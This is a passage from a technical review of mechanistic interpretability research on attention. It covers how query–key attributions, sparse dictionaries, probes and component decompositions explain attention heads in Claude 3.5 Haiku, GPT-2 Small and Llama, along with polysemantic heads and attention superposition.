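The steering results for Claude 3.5 Haiku apply to prompts with the question first, and the Llama results don't settle what happens in Haiku when the order changes. QK attributions for both orders would be a better test.

### Yellow and red bananas

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", and when they replace "yellow" with "red" it answers "No". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

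Tracing each answer backwards showed that "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. The plausible-properties feature was active only on the yellow prompt, and the discordant-statements feature was active only on the red prompt.

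Tracing one step further back showed that both features received strong input from the "banana" token. The sources were similar on the two prompts and included generic noun features as well as features for bananas. There were some differences, but none seemed to explain why the same word led to "plausible" on one prompt and "discordant" on the other.

The head loadings revealed the difference. One set of heads carried the edge on the yellow prompt, and another carried it on the red prompt. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads and discordance heads. The QK attributions then showed colour features on the query side interacting with banana features on the key side, with opposite signs in the two sets:

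| | "Yellow" with "banana" | "Red" with "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

In this account, the QK circuits check whether the colour fits. If it does, the concordance heads attend to "banana", and their OV circuits turn the information there into "plausible property" features. If it doesn't, the discordance heads attend to "banana" and write "discordant statement" features. A frozen graph that adds up all the heads would show only "banana" leading to each result.

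Kamath and colleagues tested the account on the yellow prompt by raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature in the queries of both sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less from the colour to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even with moderate steering.

This test is more specific than the "Aunt Sally" test because it substitutes one colour for another and produces the answer that the second colour would normally give. It shows that the colour information in these queries is enough to determine the answer on this prompt. But it doesn't show which information on the "banana" token the OV circuits turn into a verdict. Kamath and colleagues list this as an open question.

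Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head enough could flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads.

They suggest that the model needs more checks to succeed to accept a statement than to reject one. Different concordance heads might check different aspects of the statement, and one clear mismatch would be enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without working out the product, because the number is far too large.

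The asymmetry has a simpler possible explanation, though. As an invented example, suppose the logit for "Yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "No" on the yellow prompt, and "No" is 4 higher than "Yes" on the red one. A shift of 3 toward the other answer would flip the first answer but not the second, even if both sets of heads worked in the same way. To support the idea of separate checks, we would need to compare the starting logit differences and find concordance heads that respond to different aspects of the same statement.

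### A check that needs no features

The labels "concordance" and "discordance" depend on interpreting SAE features. Kamath and colleagues also found evidence of the difference in the model's weights alone, using the eigenvalues of the QK circuit.

An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Suppose $v$ has length 1, and the query and key positions contain it in amounts $c_i$ and $c_j$. The contribution of these two parts to the score is

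$$c_i c_j\, v^\top M v = \lambda\, c_i c_j .$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, the score rises when the two positions have the same sign along this direction and falls when they have opposite signs. If $\lambda$ is negative, the reverse happens.

For example, one direction might run from red to yellow, with "yellow" at 1, "red" at −1 and "banana" at 1. A head with an eigenvalue of 2 would then give yellow bananas a contribution of 2 and red bananas −2. If the eigenvalue were −2, those contributions would be −2 and 2. These signs match the table above, although a real head combines many directions and its eigenvalues needn't all be real numbers.

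In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the eigenvalues were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. The weights between feature pairs were skewed the same way. This agreement makes it less likely that the contrast is an artifact of how the SAE divided up the activations.

The skew toward positive eigenvalues is weaker evidence that the heads check facts, because a head that only attends to similar tokens could have the same skew. Kamath and colleagues don't compare it with the skew of the model's other heads, so we can't tell how unusual it is.

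### Checking a sum without calculating it

The same heads appeared when the model was asked whether 18+5=23. It answers "Yes", or "No" if 6 replaces 5. Kamath and colleagues found that the concordance heads attended more strongly from "23" to the second number in the sum when that number was 5, and the discordance heads did so when it was 6.

The query side had features for numbers that are 5 apart. When these features interacted with "5" on the key side, they raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. With "6", the effects reversed. Kamath's group again saw no clear sign that the model first works out the sum and compares it with 23. Instead, the model seems to use the fact that 18 and 23 are 5 apart and check whether the second number fits.

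This is evidence that the heads do more than compare fruit with colours. But it comes only from attention patterns and QK attributions. Kamath and colleagues report no intervention on the arithmetic prompt, and they say more research is needed to find out which properties the heads can check.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a parallel in four smaller open models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short word problem, an equation and a final answer, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The model had to judge whether the solution was valid. Errors were either in the equation or in the final answer, and the researchers generated 6,000 pairs of prompts for each type of error from each of eight templates.

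Every model had heads, called consistency heads, that attend strongly when the digits in the equation match those in the final answer. Other heads attend strongly when the digits differ. If a model relies on such heads, it should miss a mistake that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The results matched this prediction. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of the pairs correctly when the error was in one place, but only 12% when it was in both.

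Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the activations of six consistency heads with activations from a prompt in which only the equation was wrong. This changed whether the model detected the repeated error, and similar interventions worked in the other three models. The experiment covers far more prompts than the banana case, though all of them involve adding two single-digit numbers.

Kamath and colleagues cite these results as support for the idea that models use separate mechanisms to compute answers and to check them. However, the heads in the smaller models work somewhat differently from those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compare two written copies of a number, so they can miss an error that appears in both. The prompt "18+5=23?" contains the result only once, and the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare it with the numbers being added.

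Results from the smaller models suggest another reason why no explicit calculation showed up in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four could complete the equation correctly every time, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the correct sum became readable in the residual stream only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads in the middle layers had made their comparison. When they added Qwen-2.5-1.5B's residual stream from layer 22 back in at layer 1, the model detected many more of the repeated errors. A model can therefore compute the right answer and still not use it for the check. A trace that starts from "Yes" or "No" would miss that calculation, because it follows only what contributed to the verdict.

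## Where the query and key features come from

The explanations of attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku rely on the labels of SAE features, such as "correct answer" and "title preceding name". Any other way of splitting the two vectors would also give an exact sum, even splitting them into their raw coordinates, which mean nothing to a reader. The singular directions from Franco and Crovella's method give at most 64 terms per score in GPT-2 Small, but they come without labels.

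The components of a good basis, the set that the vectors are split into, should therefore not only sum to the original vectors but also be few enough to read and easy to name. They should account for most of the score, and changing one of them in the model should shift attention in the way its label predicts. Researchers have tried several kinds of basis, but so far none has met all of these criteria.

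### Features trained to reconstruct activations

With SAEs, researchers don't have to guess what a head attends to in order to find features. Many of the features already have labels, and the same features are nodes in the attribution graph, so a researcher who finds an important key feature can trace why it was active. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* traces a whole chain on a task about opposites. Features related to "large" and "opposite" at one position attract attention from a later position, and the OV circuits of the same heads then turn "large" into "small", a step that was only a hypothesis in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

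Even when the two circuits share features, different features can matter in each. Friedman and colleagues point this out in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), because their search assumes that a key feature which affects a head's output also affects its attention. The "Aunt Sally" prompt is a counterexample, where the heads copied "Sally" features but their attention depended on features for the names of aunts and uncles.

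The main objection to SAE features concerns how researchers train them. The standard loss, as *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) gives it, has one term for reconstruction and one for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \phi \sum_f |a_f| .$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. No term in this loss involves attention. Suppose the residual stream has 100 units of variance, and a head reads a part of the stream that contains 8 of them. An SAE that explains 95% of the variance misses 5 units. If all 5 lie in the part that the head reads, the error terms account for more than half of the variance the head reads, even though the SAE looks accurate.

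Friedman and colleagues also doubt that pre-trained SAE features are the best unit for describing attention, and suggest training SAEs on queries and keys instead. *S$^3$-Attention* (2026), which uses attention to retrieve relevant parts of long texts, similarly trains an SAE on keys and applies it to queries, so queries and keys share the same features. A match is easy to read because the same feature is active in both. However, activations can't be negative, so a feature paired with itself can only raise the score, and any inhibition has to come from pairs of different features.

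Another option is to change what the SAE learns to reproduce. An end-to-end SAE replaces the model's activations with its own output. The rest of the model then runs on that output, and the SAE learns to keep the final predictions the same. This favours features that affect the predictions, but those features can affect them through any part of the model.

### Dictionaries trained on the attention pattern

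Even an SAE trained to reconstruct keys and queries directly has to capture differences that barely affect attention after the softmax. Suppose "Sue" scores 3.5 and the only other token scores −5. If the other token's score fell to −10, the attention to "Sue" would change by only about 0.0002. A reconstruction loss would still penalise the SAE for getting that difference wrong.

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2024 post, Wynroe and Sharkey trained features to reproduce the attention pattern instead. For each of three layers of GPT-2 Small, they trained two networks of 2,400 features each. Both take the normalised residual stream as input. One outputs the queries for all 12 heads in the layer, and the other outputs the keys.

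Let $A(q,k)$ be the attention pattern that queries $q$ and keys $k$ produce, and let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{k}$ for the networks' outputs, and leaving out the relative weights of the terms, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(A(\hat q,\hat k),\,A(q,k)\big) + D\big(A(q,\hat k),\,A(q,k)\big) + D\big(A(\hat q,k),\,A(q,k)\big) + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

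The first term would be enough to get the pattern right, but it would not change if both networks rotated their outputs in the same way, because every dot product would stay the same. The second and third terms prevent such a rotation by combining each network's output with the model's real queries or keys. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers said training also worked without these two terms, but took longer and ended with slightly larger errors.

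The next step is to find which pairs of features matter. Two dictionaries of 2,400 features each and 12 heads give 2,400 × 2,400 × 12, or about 69 million, virtual weights. Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons not to simply pick the largest. Two features with a large weight between them may have small activations whenever they occur together, or they may never occur together in the right order. The model could even save space by giving such pairs large weights, since those weights would never affect a score.

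They therefore trained a mask $m$, with one entry for each virtual weight $V$. In head $h$, the score becomes

$$\hat{s}^{\,h}_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f^{(i)}\, m^h_{fg}\, V^h_{fg}\, a_g^{(j)} + \text{bias terms}.$$

The mask starts with every entry at 1. Training pushes entries towards zero while keeping the resulting attention pattern close to the original.

The mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries, leaving 25,000 to 51,000 per layer. Most of the removed entries belonged to features that had stopped activating during training, so that percentage overstates how selective the method is. Among entries for features that remained in use, the mask removed 80–90%. Each layer had only 144 to 270 query features and 256 to 524 key features still in use. Typically, 14 to 20 of each were active at once.

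The model performed nearly as well with these patterns as with the real ones. However, this test is easy to pass because, as the post acknowledges, removing a layer's attention pattern altogether does less damage than removing other components. A rough comparison in the comments is more informative. Dictionaries trained to reconstruct the queries and keys themselves needed about 16,000 features to produce similarly accurate patterns. The researchers spent little time on that version and may not have trained it well, but the difference in feature count supports their view that attention ignores much of the variation in queries and keys.

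Some of the features are informative. For example, one query feature was active on a large share of tokens and had no obvious meaning in the texts that activated it most. Its strongest key features included one that was active only on the special token at the start of a text, a common attention sink. The query feature seems to make heads attend to this default token, so that they do very little. But many features and pairs were "extremely opaque", and Wynroe and Sharkey warn that it is easy to see meaning in a pair that has none.

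Training on the pattern also has drawbacks. The features are specific to one layer's attention, so they don't come with labels or links to an existing attribution graph. The method has to start from the full table of pairs. With 30,000 features on each side, 12 heads would need about 10.8 billion entries. One reader of the post worried that the features might mix a token's position with its meaning, which would make them harder to interpret.

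### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

Lee and colleagues choose a feature in advance and find the part of a head's query and key vectors that responds to it, so they don't need a dictionary.

They collect many queries $q$ and pair each with two keys. The key $k^+$ has the same value of the feature as the query, and $k^-$ has a different value. Everything else about the two keys is the same, or at least doesn't differ systematically. They then average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

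$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^\top\right].$$

The paper calls these averages covariances, although the means aren't subtracted first. The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to the average difference between $q^\top k^+$ and $q^\top k^-$, so the matrix describes how much a match raises the score and which directions contribute to the increase.

In a small example, suppose a head's queries and keys have two coordinates. The first encodes a feature $z$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second encodes something unrelated. For matching keys, the product of the first coordinates is always 1. For non-matching keys it is always −1. The unrelated coordinates have the same average product $c$ in both groups, so

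$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Everything unrelated to the feature cancels. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the two coordinates are independent and have mean zero. In real heads, features don't line up with coordinates, so Lee and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^\top$. The first columns of $U$ span the part of query space that carries the feature, and the first columns of $V$ span the matching part of key space. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

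### A test with known answers

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on an artificial task in which they knew the features. Each input contained 16 vectors, each of which encoded two hidden variables, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ coordinates, and one of ten labels. A final vector encoded the same values of the two variables as one of the 16, but in a different way. The head had to attend to the matching vector and output its label. Most of the trained heads were 99% accurate.

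The method recovered the correct ranks of both variables as long as $r_1 + r_2$ did not exceed the head's dimension, which was 8 or 16. When one variable had three coordinates that could each be 1 or −1, the recovered parts of the queries and keys lay at the same eight corners of a cube.

They also tested the recovered directions by swapping. If $P = VV^\top$ projects a key onto a variable's directions, the swap changes the key at position $j$ to

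$$\tilde{k}_j = k_j + P\,(k_m - k_j)$$

and makes the reverse change at position $m$. Swapping both variables between the matching vector and another one moved all the attention to the other vector, over 51,200 test inputs. Swapping random directions moved much less. This control becomes less useful when $r_1 + r_2$ is close to the head's dimension, because a random swap of that size replaces almost the whole key.

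When the two variables together had more coordinates than the head had dimensions, the method no longer recovered the correct ranks, because the head had put the variables in superposition. With $r_1 = r_2 = 6$ and a head dimension of 8, for example, the table of interactions between query coordinates and key coordinates has 12 rows but a rank of at most 8. The head can't match all 12 coordinates separately, so coordinates of one variable also interact with coordinates of the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that this interference does little harm because, after the softmax, the highest score usually gets most of the attention anyway.

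The same problem affects lists of SAE feature pairs. A nonzero virtual weight between two features could be part of a useful rule or a by-product of fitting many features into 64 or 128 dimensions. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real models.

The heads also used smaller units than the researchers had defined. When there was enough room, a head matched each coordinate of a three-coordinate variable separately. The contrast between matching and non-matching keys returns whatever variable it was set up to find, even if the head works with parts of that variable.

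### Categories and boxes in Llama

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They first tested it on heads that pick out list items in a given category, such as fruits. They built 2,000 prompts and selected the three heads that did this most clearly. Keys for items in the requested category counted as matching, and keys for all other items as non-matching.

For each of five categories, $\Delta C$ had rank 1, but this may partly reflect the design of the test. If the query hardly varies among prompts that ask for fruits, $\Delta C$ is close to one fixed query vector times the average difference between the two groups of keys, and such a product always has rank 1. The result therefore doesn't show that these heads represent "fruit" with only one direction.

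The swaps are stronger evidence. On 1,000 new prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped the five category directions between an item in the requested category and one outside it. Some of the attention moved to the wrong item, far more than when they swapped five random directions. But some stayed with the original item, so these heads must also use information outside the five directions.

Rank can still be useful for understanding a head. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) fits a rank-one approximation to the scores of five heads, using prompts on which a model either kept its answer or changed it under persuasion. In this approximation, each score is a query number times a key number, apart from the effect of position. The query number was positive on every prompt tested, so it never changed which tokens scored highest, only how strongly the head favored them. For example, if two tokens have key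 numbers 2 and 1, a query number of 1 gives the first token 73% of the attention, and a query number of 2 gives it 88%.

The second test by Lee and colleagues involves two features at once. Each prompt puts nine objects in labelled boxes, with sentences such as "The jam is in Box Z", and ends with a question about which box contains one of them. A model could find the right box by using the fact that jam was in the second sentence (order) or by matching the word "jam" (lexical identity). Earlier research had found that models use both methods.

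To isolate order, Lee and colleagues kept the same set of objects and always asked about the same one, but shuffled the sentences. They took the matching key from the box at the queried object's position in the order, and the non-matching keys from the other boxes. To isolate lexical identity, they made a copy of each prompt that asked about a different object. They then took the matching key from the original object's box and the non-matching key from the other object's box. The rank was usually 2 or 3 for order and 9 or 10 for lexical identity. Both ranks stopped growing once the prompts contained enough objects.

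Swapping either set of directions between the right box and a wrong one moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect. These results, from 1,000 prompts, are causal evidence that a head adds two matches. By contrast, Kamath and colleagues reported only a list of contributions for the two matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt.

Each query can also be split into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder, $q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{lex}} + q_\perp$, which gives an exact sum for the score:

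$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_{\text{order}}^\top k_j + q_{\text{lex}}^\top k_j + q_\perp^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The remainder plays the same role as the SAE error terms. Any overlap between the order and lexical directions counts towards whichever part is taken first, and Lee and colleagues take order first because it has fewer dimensions. In the prompt they plot, part of each score remained unexplained. The head seemed to rely more on lexical identity than on order, although that could be because the lexical part has more dimensions. The order and lexical parts each favoured a different wrong box, and these errors might not show up in the attention pattern.

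The method's main limitation is that someone has to name a feature first and construct examples that vary it. If a head responds to a feature nobody has thought of, that feature will only show up as part of the remainder. Lee and colleagues would like an unsupervised version, but they expect components that all make a head attend to the same token to be hard to interpret.

### When many features form one curve

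A long list of feature pairs can be correct but hide a simpler rule. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model sees tokens, not characters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that count with the width of earlier lines.

The analysis started with an attribution graph and QK attributions. In the heads that detect the end of a line, the top key feature was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long", and the top query feature was "the current character count is 35–50". Several such features were usually active together at different strengths. Ten features represented the current character count, each covering a range that overlapped with its neighbours. This suggested that the model represented the count as a position along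 a curve, and that each feature covered one stretch of it.

Gurnee and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from the model's activations. They trained one for each character count from 1 to 150 and one for each line width. Each probe has a direction in the residual stream, so they could pass the count directions through a head's query matrix and the width directions through its key matrix.

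Before this step, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. In the head's query and key space, the similarity rose to almost 1. The best match for each width was a slightly smaller count, so the head attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

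A circle shows how this can work. Put count $i$ at angle $\theta i$ and width $k$ at angle $\theta k$, and let the query matrix rotate every count by $\theta \epsilon$. The score is then proportional to

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(i + \epsilon - k)\big),$$

which is highest when the line has exactly $\epsilon$ characters left, whatever its width. With counts and widths along a straight line, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing and never peaks at the right place. The model's real curve lies mostly in six dimensions, which lets it separate nearby counts better than a circle could.

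This rule replaces a table of weights between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of the feature-by-feature description a "complexity tax". They also looked for more heads with different offsets because of this rule. One head gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads to tell these cases apart.

Two experiments tested the account. The first replaced the part of the activations that represents the character count, which changed whether the model predicted a newline. The second inserted the characters "@@", which mark line positions in files that record code changes, into ordinary text. Some of the heads that count characters attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.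 The first experiment shows that the model uses the count, and the second shows that misdirected attention can disrupt the count. Neither experiment changes the match between count and width inside a single head.

The team first tried to study the task with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they didn't know to separate line width from character count, or that the width was represented only on newline tokens. They learned from the features which quantities to probe.

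The features were also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and only understood them after testing them on text wrapped at known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the study on open models, reports that automatic labels often miss the features' role in counting. This weakens one of the main arguments for SAE features, since an existing label may not describe what a feature does in a particular head.

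### Splitting a score by where it came from

The residual stream has another natural set of parts, because it is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, use these outputs as components. In GPT-2 Small, a head in layer 10 (counting from 0) has ten layers below it. Each of these contributes 12 heads and an MLP, so with the embedding there are 131 components on each side. If $c_{kj}$ is what component $k$ wrote at position $j$, the score is

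$$s_{ij} = \sum_k x_i^\top M c_{kj}.$$

This requires no training and leaves no reconstruction error, although Chen and colleagues omit the model's bias terms. They handle normalisation the same way as QK attribution.

They measure a component's influence on a head's attention from one position as the standard deviation of its contributions across the key positions. A component that adds 5 to every score gets 0, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention. One that adds 2 to the score for "Sue" and nothing to the scores for the other two tokens gets 0.94.

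The same idea lets them trace a prediction back to the input by dividing the credit at each head between its queries, keys and values. On 100 prompts from the indirect object task, this method ranked the correct name as the most important token 97% of the time, compared with 21% for a version that followed only the keys. Following only the keys therefore misses much of the influence that passes through the queries and values, though the 97% figure is high partly because the model copies the name it predicts.

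The scores were checked by removing components from the input to later attention layers in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, removing components with higher scores usually did more damage, with average rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.86. This shows that the scores capture a component's overall importance on ordinary text, but it doesn't test the explanation of any particular attention score.

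The drawback is that knowing which component affected a score doesn't tell a researcher what information it contributed. A researcher might learn that the MLP in layer 0 raised a score, but not which of the many kinds of information it writes was responsible. The tracing experiments also cover only one well-understood task, and the calculation is already much slower for the 6.9-billion-parameter model than for GPT-2 Small. Another option is to split the model's weights instead of its activations, as Goodfire does with parameter decomposition.

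### Different answers for the same head

The methods differ in what a person has to provide and in how researchers have tested them:

| Basis | What a person provides | Cost | What remains unexplained | Tests by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features (Kamath and colleagues) | Labels, afterwards | An SAE for every layer | Error terms | Steering on a few prompts |
| Pattern-trained pairs (Wynroe and Sharkey) | Labels, afterwards | Two dictionaries and a mask per layer | Masked pairs and errors in the pattern | Replacing whole attention patterns |
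| Contrasted keys (Lee and colleagues) | The feature and examples of it | A few thousand prompts, no training | The remainder of the query | Swaps on 1,000 prompts |
| Probes (Gurnee and colleagues) | The quantity to look for | A probe for every value | Anything else the head compares | Changed counts and inserted text |
| Earlier components (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing | No training, but slow for large models | What each component means | Removing components on ordinary text |

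Three groups of researchers have used different bases to analyse head 0 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the name movers in the indirect object task. Their results show how much the choice of basis can affect the answer. Wynroe and Sharkey found that the head's strongest pair on this task has a key feature that is active on names. The same key feature also matches another query feature that is active on titles, which usually come before a name. Makelov and colleagues found that the head lowers the scores of both names and uses their order to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues analysed this head together with two other name movers, and found that the strongest contributions to the three heads' queries came from the heads known for suppressing the repeated name.

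These results are compatible. Makelov and colleagues subtract the average over all prompts, so their features can't include a general tendency to attend to names. Wynroe and Sharkey's key feature is active on names in general, so it can explain why the head attends to names but not why it attends to "Mary" rather than "John". Chen and colleagues identify which heads shaped the query, but not what information those heads wrote into it.

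## Whether a single head is the right unit

QK attribution explains one head at a time, whichever components a researcher chooses. This assumes that it makes sense to explain a head by itself, which turned out not to be true of most neurons.

The assumption could fail for heads in three ways. A head can be polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours. Several heads can share one behaviour, and when this sharing lets a layer fit in more behaviours than it has heads, it is called attention superposition. A behaviour can also be high-rank, meaning it compares or copies so many independent things at once that no short list of directions describes it.

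These problems affect QK attribution differently. If a head is polysemantic, the feature pairs from one prompt describe only one of its functions. If several heads share a function, the list of feature pairs for each head can be correct and still leave out most of the mechanism. If a behaviour is high-rank, the list can be complete but change with every prompt, with no obvious rule connecting the lists.

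### One head with three behaviours

In May 2026, Anthropic's HeadVis paper described a polysemantic head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was among the early-layer heads that Gurnee and colleagues had studied in wrapped text, where it measures the width of a line by attending from one newline to the previous one. In the ordinary text on which the head was most active, the HeadVis researchers saw two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head often attends from one piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

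The head's queries and keys might be much the same in all of these cases, even though the cases look different to a reader. To check, the researchers collected the queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where the head's output was largest. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters along the first few directions, with one cluster for each behaviour. The researchers had labelled the points using fixed rules about tokens, such as a three-digit number right after a "1", so the labels did not depend on the PCA.

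Anthropic's researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, and the three behaviours cover most of the examples they saw. But they use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. PCA picks out the directions in which vectors differ most, but these can have no effect on the attention score, and two behaviours that differ only in less prominent directions would look like one cluster. Choosing the pairs with the largest outputs could also hide behaviours in which the head writes little. A stronger test, which Anthropic proposes as future work, would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output.

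QK attributions for a single year agree with the attention pattern. They pair a "current token is 1" feature on the key side with a feature for the three-digit ending on the query side. This explanation holds for most of the years in question but not for the last few of the 1900s, and it doesn't show that the head also handles newlines.

Measurements of a whole head are more exposed to this problem. For example, the eigenvalues that distinguished concordance heads from discordance heads come from the full QK circuit, so any other function those heads have would also affect the eigenvalues. Switching off a polysemantic head to test one behaviour would also disrupt its other behaviours.

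### Why a neuron could not do this alone

A neuron in an MLP layer always writes along the same direction, with varying strength. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 both on Korean text and on academic citations. Later layers receive the same vector from it in both cases, so they can distinguish the two only if the outputs of other neurons differ. The information is therefore spread over several neurons, which is superposition by definition.

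A head can write along many directions. If it has two behaviours that use different ones, its output at position $i$ from position $j$ is

$$A_{ij}\left(o_1 v_1^\top + o_2 v_2^\top\right) x_j .$$

When token $j$ is a year, $x_j$ contains information along $v_1$, which the head writes along $o_1$. When token $j$ is a newline, the information is along $v_2$, and the head writes it along $o_2$. A later component that reads only $o_2$ therefore gets the line width and nothing from the years, without needing another head to tell the two apart.

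Anthropic's researchers conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition, but they have not determined which is true of the line-width head. Dividing that head into smaller heads would be enough to separate its jobs unless there is superposition, in which case other heads would also contain parts of those jobs.

### Behaviours that need many dimensions

Suppose a head attends to an earlier copy of the current word, whatever that word is, and the text contains each of 10 possible words once. In the simplest design, every word has its own direction, so the matching word gets a high score and the others get zero. The table of scores then has rank 10.

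The head could have a lower rank if it used much larger scores. For example, it could place the words around a circle, which takes only two dimensions, but each word's neighbours would then score almost as highly as the word itself. To get 90% of the attention, the right word would need a score of about 15 on the circle, compared with 4.4 when every word has its own direction. With 100 words, these scores would rise to nearly 1,500 and 6.8 respectively. A curve works well for line widths, where confusing 50 with 51 does little harm, but a head that has to distinguish many unrelated words needs more dimensions.

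A rank-one match is easy to describe, but ten rank-one descriptions may not explain a rank-10 match. Rotating the query and key together leaves the score unchanged, so the choice of directions is partly arbitrary and a single dimension may not mean anything by itself. An explanation therefore has to describe the dimensions together. SAE features provide named directions, but one rule about matching words can then become hundreds of feature pairs.

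It is still unclear how many dimensions real behaviours need. The matches that Lee and colleagues found in their box prompts took between two and ten dimensions. According to Anthropic, earlier research has interpreted features with ranks of roughly two to six. Anthropic suspects that the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions has a single behaviour that may be irreducibly high-rank.

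An experiment by Jermyn and colleagues suggests that rank-one matches are not enough. They trained one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, and let each query feature interact only with its paired key feature. They had trouble finding a version that faithfully reproduced the head's attention pattern with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions.

In almost every version, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many features the researchers added. Some were specific, such as one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of rank-one features can't model how attention patterns form, though they couldn't rule out a problem with the training. They moved on to features with more dimensions.

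### How heads can share a behaviour

Researchers have deliberately produced attention superposition in toy models. Anthropic's version used skip-trigrams, rules such as "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains why a model can't always give each rule its own head. The OV circuit receives only the earlier token, so a head that attends to A writes in the same direction whatever the current token is. If A belongs to more rules than there are heads, the rules have to share heads.

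An example with invented numbers shows how two heads can implement three rules. Each head writes its own fixed vector when it attends to A. Let $a$ and $b$ be the attention that the first and second heads give to A. The logits for three possible next tokens are $a$ for C1, $b$ for C2 and $0.7(a+b)$ for C3.

| Current token | First head's attention to A | Second head's attention to A | C1 | C2 | C3 |
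|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0.7 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0.7 |
| B3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.4** |

QK attribution could correctly explain why each head attends to A when the current token is B3. But the first head does the same for B1 and the second does the same for B2, so neither head alone accounts for the answer C3, which comes from both heads attending to A at once.

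*Gated Attention Blocks* describes a way to undo this sharing in toy models. It trains a modified attention block to copy the original's behaviour while penalising the use of its QK circuits, and reports that each rule ends up in a single head. Researchers know a toy model's rules in advance, but for a real language model they don't, so they need a method that also discovers the behaviours.

### Layers trained to replace attention

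Researchers have trained three kinds of replacement for the heads in an attention layer. All three describe the layer's output as a sum of a few active units, each writing along a single direction. They differ in how they treat the attention pattern.

An attention-output SAE splits the vector that the layer produces at one position into features, without using the attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues found these features broadly interpretable, including some for induction and for succession, such as continuing from one number to the next. But different heads can contribute to the same feature on different prompts, so a feature has no fixed connection to any head. Nor does a feature show where the information arriving at that position came from.

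A multi-token transcoder keeps the model's own attention patterns and mixes them. Each feature has an activation $a_j$ at every earlier position and a fixed weight $\ell_h$ for every head in the layer. At position $i$, it writes along its output direction with strength

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_h \ell_h A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_j .$$

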